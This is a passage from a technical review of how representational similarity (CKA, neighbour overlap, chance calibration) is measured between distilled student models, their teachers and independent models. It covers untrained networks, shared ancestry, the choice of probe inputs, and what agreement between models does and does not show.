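Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width. With k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

### Similarity between untrained networks

Untrained language models can also score highly, and two studies disagree on whether they score higher than trained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones, and conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their architecture. Tang and colleagues compared seven models from several developers with versions of the same models whose weights they had randomised. The trained models averaged 0.69 and the randomised ones 0.46,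 so Tang and colleagues attribute a large part of the similarity to training.

The results may conflict because only one study used a correction for chance. Tang and colleagues used debiased CKA, while the formula in Usama and Chang has no correction. Untrained models may spread their activations over more directions, which would raise the score they get by chance. But the two studies also used different models and inputs, so this explanation is a guess until someone computes both scores on the same activations.

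Even the debiased figure of 0.46 is well above zero. A network with random weights still tends to give similar activations to similar inputs, so two random networks partly agree because both preserve some of the similarities between the input texts. Some of the similarity between independent models was therefore there before training. Randomising the weights of the student and the teacher and comparing them again would show how much.

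### Whether global convergence survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues developed a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each of its activations is paired with the wrong input in the other network, and recompute the score. After 200 shuffles they take a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

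(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, τ would be close to 0.953. The two inflated scores, 0.983 and 0.970, would then return to about 0.64 and 0.36.

Searching across layers also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues therefore also take the highest score across layer pairs within each shuffle.

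Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs are.

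In October 2026, Shi and colleagues disputed the negative half of this result. They argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend, because the pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and that may not be the pair with the highest actual score.

Suppose a small model's best pair of layers scores 0.30 and no pair has a chance level above 0.10. Its calibrated score is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. A larger model's best pair scores 0.40, also with a chance level of 0.10, but an unrelated pair of layers has a chance level of 0.30. The larger model's calibrated score is 0.10/0.70, or 0.14. It appears less aligned than the small model, although its best pair exceeds its own chance level by more.

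In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared preselected layers, either at mid-depth or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's sign. They conclude that global convergence is an open question.

Both sides accept the trend in neighbour overlap, but the score may fall only because the number of inputs grows while k stays at 10. As inputs are added, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each input, so the score depends on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues recommend interpreting it relative to k/n, the share of inputs that count as neighbours. Ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs then correspond to 10,000 among a million.

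Researchers can avoid this dispute in a distillation experiment. A student and a control student with the same architecture have the same layers, so researchers can choose which layers to compare beforehand instead of taking the maximum score across layers. They should still calibrate or debias the scores, because distillation may change how many directions the activations use.

### Resemblance that precedes distillation

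Language-model students often descend from the same pretrained model as their teachers, and this alone can raise their similarity close to the maximum. *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured this similarity before any distillation. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, and three of its teachers were models of the same size and lineage, further trained in mathematics, code or logic. Over the first 25 layers, the average CKA between the student and each of these teachers was between 0.987 and 0.992.

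The width of the networks can't explain these scores. Fang and colleagues used 24,568 token positions and the models have 1,536 dimensions, so even evenly spread random features would score only about 0.06. (Positions in the same response are not independent of each other, which makes this a rough figure.)

Distillation could have raised the similarity score by at most about 0.01, so a score of 0.99 measured only afterward would not prove that the student had absorbed its teacher's representations. The last layer left more room for an increase, with scores of 0.886 to 0.930. A small increase can result from a score already being near its maximum rather than from a lack of copying, as with the teachers' correct answers, where students had little room to agree more.

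Three larger teachers showed a very different pattern, although they were also built on Qwen models. Their similarity to the student fell to 0.116–0.124 at layer 13, was high again by layer 21, and ended at 0.536–0.635. How closely related these models appear to be therefore depends on whether the middle or later layers are compared.

Nor does similarity reliably reveal ancestry. Tang and colleagues compared the basic and chat versions of seven models. Debiased CKA averaged 0.801 between two versions of the same model and 0.646 between unrelated models, but the ranges overlapped. The basic version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.685, than to its own chat version, at 0.674. (Tang and colleagues count these two as unrelated because neither derives from the other, but they come from the same developer and may share training data.)

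Shared initial weights can also make a student resemble its teacher in ways that have nothing to do with the world. Shi and colleagues analysed a linear network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. Two runs can reach equally good solutions that stretch the features differently, depending on their initial weights. With infinitely small training steps and no penalty on large weights, the CKA between the runs stays below 1 however much data they receive. A student that started from the same weights as its teacher could stretch the features in the same way, which would look as if it had copied the private part. The proof covers only this simple network, and some of their tests on ordinary trained networks contradicted its predictions.

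To control for ancestry, researchers can measure the student before distillation and train a second student from the same starting weights with a different teacher. They can also train the student from scratch with new initial weights. For a language model that learns only from synthetic text, the independent model would be a model of the same design trained from scratch on human text. Any remaining resemblance between the student and its teacher would have to come through the text or from similarities between their architectures.

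### Students of a teacher that knows nothing

Even a student trained from scratch can have useful features that did not come from its teacher. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) used untrained teachers with random weights. A student with the same architecture learned to match its teacher's outputs on real images, without labels. The researchers then froze both networks and trained a linear classifier on the features of each.

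| Network and images | Teacher's features | Student's features | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 35.5% | 46.0% | 39.0% |
| VGG11, CIFAR10 | 36.6% | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 4.9% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| VGG11, TinyImageNet | 5.3% | 12.9% | 3.3% |

In every case the student's features were more useful than the teacher's and than the raw pixels. Students did best when they started near the teacher's weights, but they still improved considerably on the teacher when they started elsewhere. Because the teacher had no knowledge to pass on, Sarnthein and colleagues attribute the gain to the training process, in which the student learns regularities in the images while it is trained to match arbitrary targets. When they replaced the real images with random noise, the features became much worse.

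A student can therefore move toward what independent models share because it sees real inputs, whatever its teacher knows. To credit the teacher, researchers need a control student that learns from a random teacher on the same inputs. Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment reversed this setup by using a trained teacher and noise inputs, so what the student learned about digits had to come from the teacher.

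The same separation isn't possible when the student learns from text written by the teacher. A random language model writes gibberish, so replacing the teacher with a random one also removes all information about the world from the inputs. The benefit may therefore not extend to students of generated text. Sarnthein and colleagues studied only images, and they used a linear classifier, which measures how useful features are rather than how closely they match those of other models.

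### Which inputs to compare

All of these scores depend on the probes, the inputs that researchers run through the models. Probes taken from the same teacher's text, the obvious choice for a student trained on synthetic text, may miss the differences that matter. They leave out anything that never appears in the teacher's text, and they can't separate different situations that the text describes in the same words, so similarity scores computed on them don't cover these cases.

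Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, show that results on synthetic inputs can carry over very poorly to real ones. Using 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs, they constructed a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5% of the generated images but 99.25% of the real ones. A sufficiently flexible network can behave arbitrarily where there are no synthetic examples, and tests on synthetic data cannot detect this. Networks they trained in the ordinary way were much less extreme, and those with fewer errors on synthetic images tended to have fewer on real ones too.

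Odunlami and colleagues measured classification errors, but the same logic applies to representations. Two models that arrange a teacher's text identically may arrange human text differently. Ordinary training probably makes a complete reversal unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that a similarity measured on one kind of text holds on the other.

Ojha and colleagues found a large effect of this sort in a small experiment. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits in plain grey, on coloured backgrounds and on pieces of photographs, while the students saw only the grey digits. The researchers measured how much the students' regions for each digit overlapped with the teacher's.

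| Probe images | Independent student | Student of the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grey digits | 0.911 | 0.934 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| Pieces of photographs | 0.469 | 0.587 |

Distillation seemed to make almost no difference on the kind of image that both students had trained on, but it made a large difference on coloured backgrounds, which neither had seen. Test inputs from the student's training distribution can therefore hide the teacher's influence, because any competent model behaves similarly on them. A comparison needs separate scores for the teacher's text, human text, and inputs that the teacher is known to get wrong.

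Mixing very different subjects can also make all three scores high. If half of the probes are recipes and half are proofs, almost any model will separate the recipes from the proofs, and this coarse division can dominate CKA. Shuffling the inputs freely would not correct for it, because that breaks up the subjects as well. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped inputs call for restricted shuffles, which here would mean swapping recipes only with recipes and proofs only with proofs. The calibrated score would then measure agreement beyond the subject.

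### What independent models have in common

In the additive model, the shared part is whatever capable models have in common, which may not be reality. Independent language models may share misconceptions from the same human writing, effects of their similar architectures, or a way of processing questions that none of them understands.

Usama and Chang found some evidence of the last possibility. They gave 14 language models 800 questions in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the questions that at most four models answered correctly, and 0.830 on those that at least ten answered correctly. If similarity came mainly from an accurate picture of the world, we would expect it to be highest where the models were right.

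The pattern was reversed in mathematics, with 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones, and the difference was negligible for common-sense questions. Usama and Chang suggest that few procedures give the right answer to an arithmetic problem, so models that succeed must work alike, whereas questions in other fields can be answered in several ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs an independent test. Hard and easy questions also differ in their wording, which could affect similarity whether or not the models understand them.

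Landau and Keren raise a more basic objection, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent "dog or horse in poor light", with no mistakes. A record of when the state is active doesn't show which it represents. If ten networks all respond in the same way, their similarity scores will be perfect, but they may all be making the same mistake.

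Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. In a related test, Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model's answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, against 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant directions from the activations, only 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers changed. The models had a little information in common about their own correctness, but it hardly affected their answers, so finding the same information in a student and in independent models doesn't show that it affects the student's answers.

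In the additive model, the same agreement between models can occur with different degrees of accuracy. If the whole shared part, with its variance of 0.6, is an accurate picture of the world, each model's correlation with the truth is √0.6, or 0.77. If only 0.4 of this variance is accurate and the other 0.2 is an error common to all the models, the correlation falls to √0.4, or 0.63. In both cases, the student that copied half of its teacher's private part scores 0.8 with the teacher and 0.6 with the independent model, and the teacher and the independent model score 0.6 with each other. Detecting the common error would require a similarity table based on the world rather than on any model, such as the measured distances between cities.
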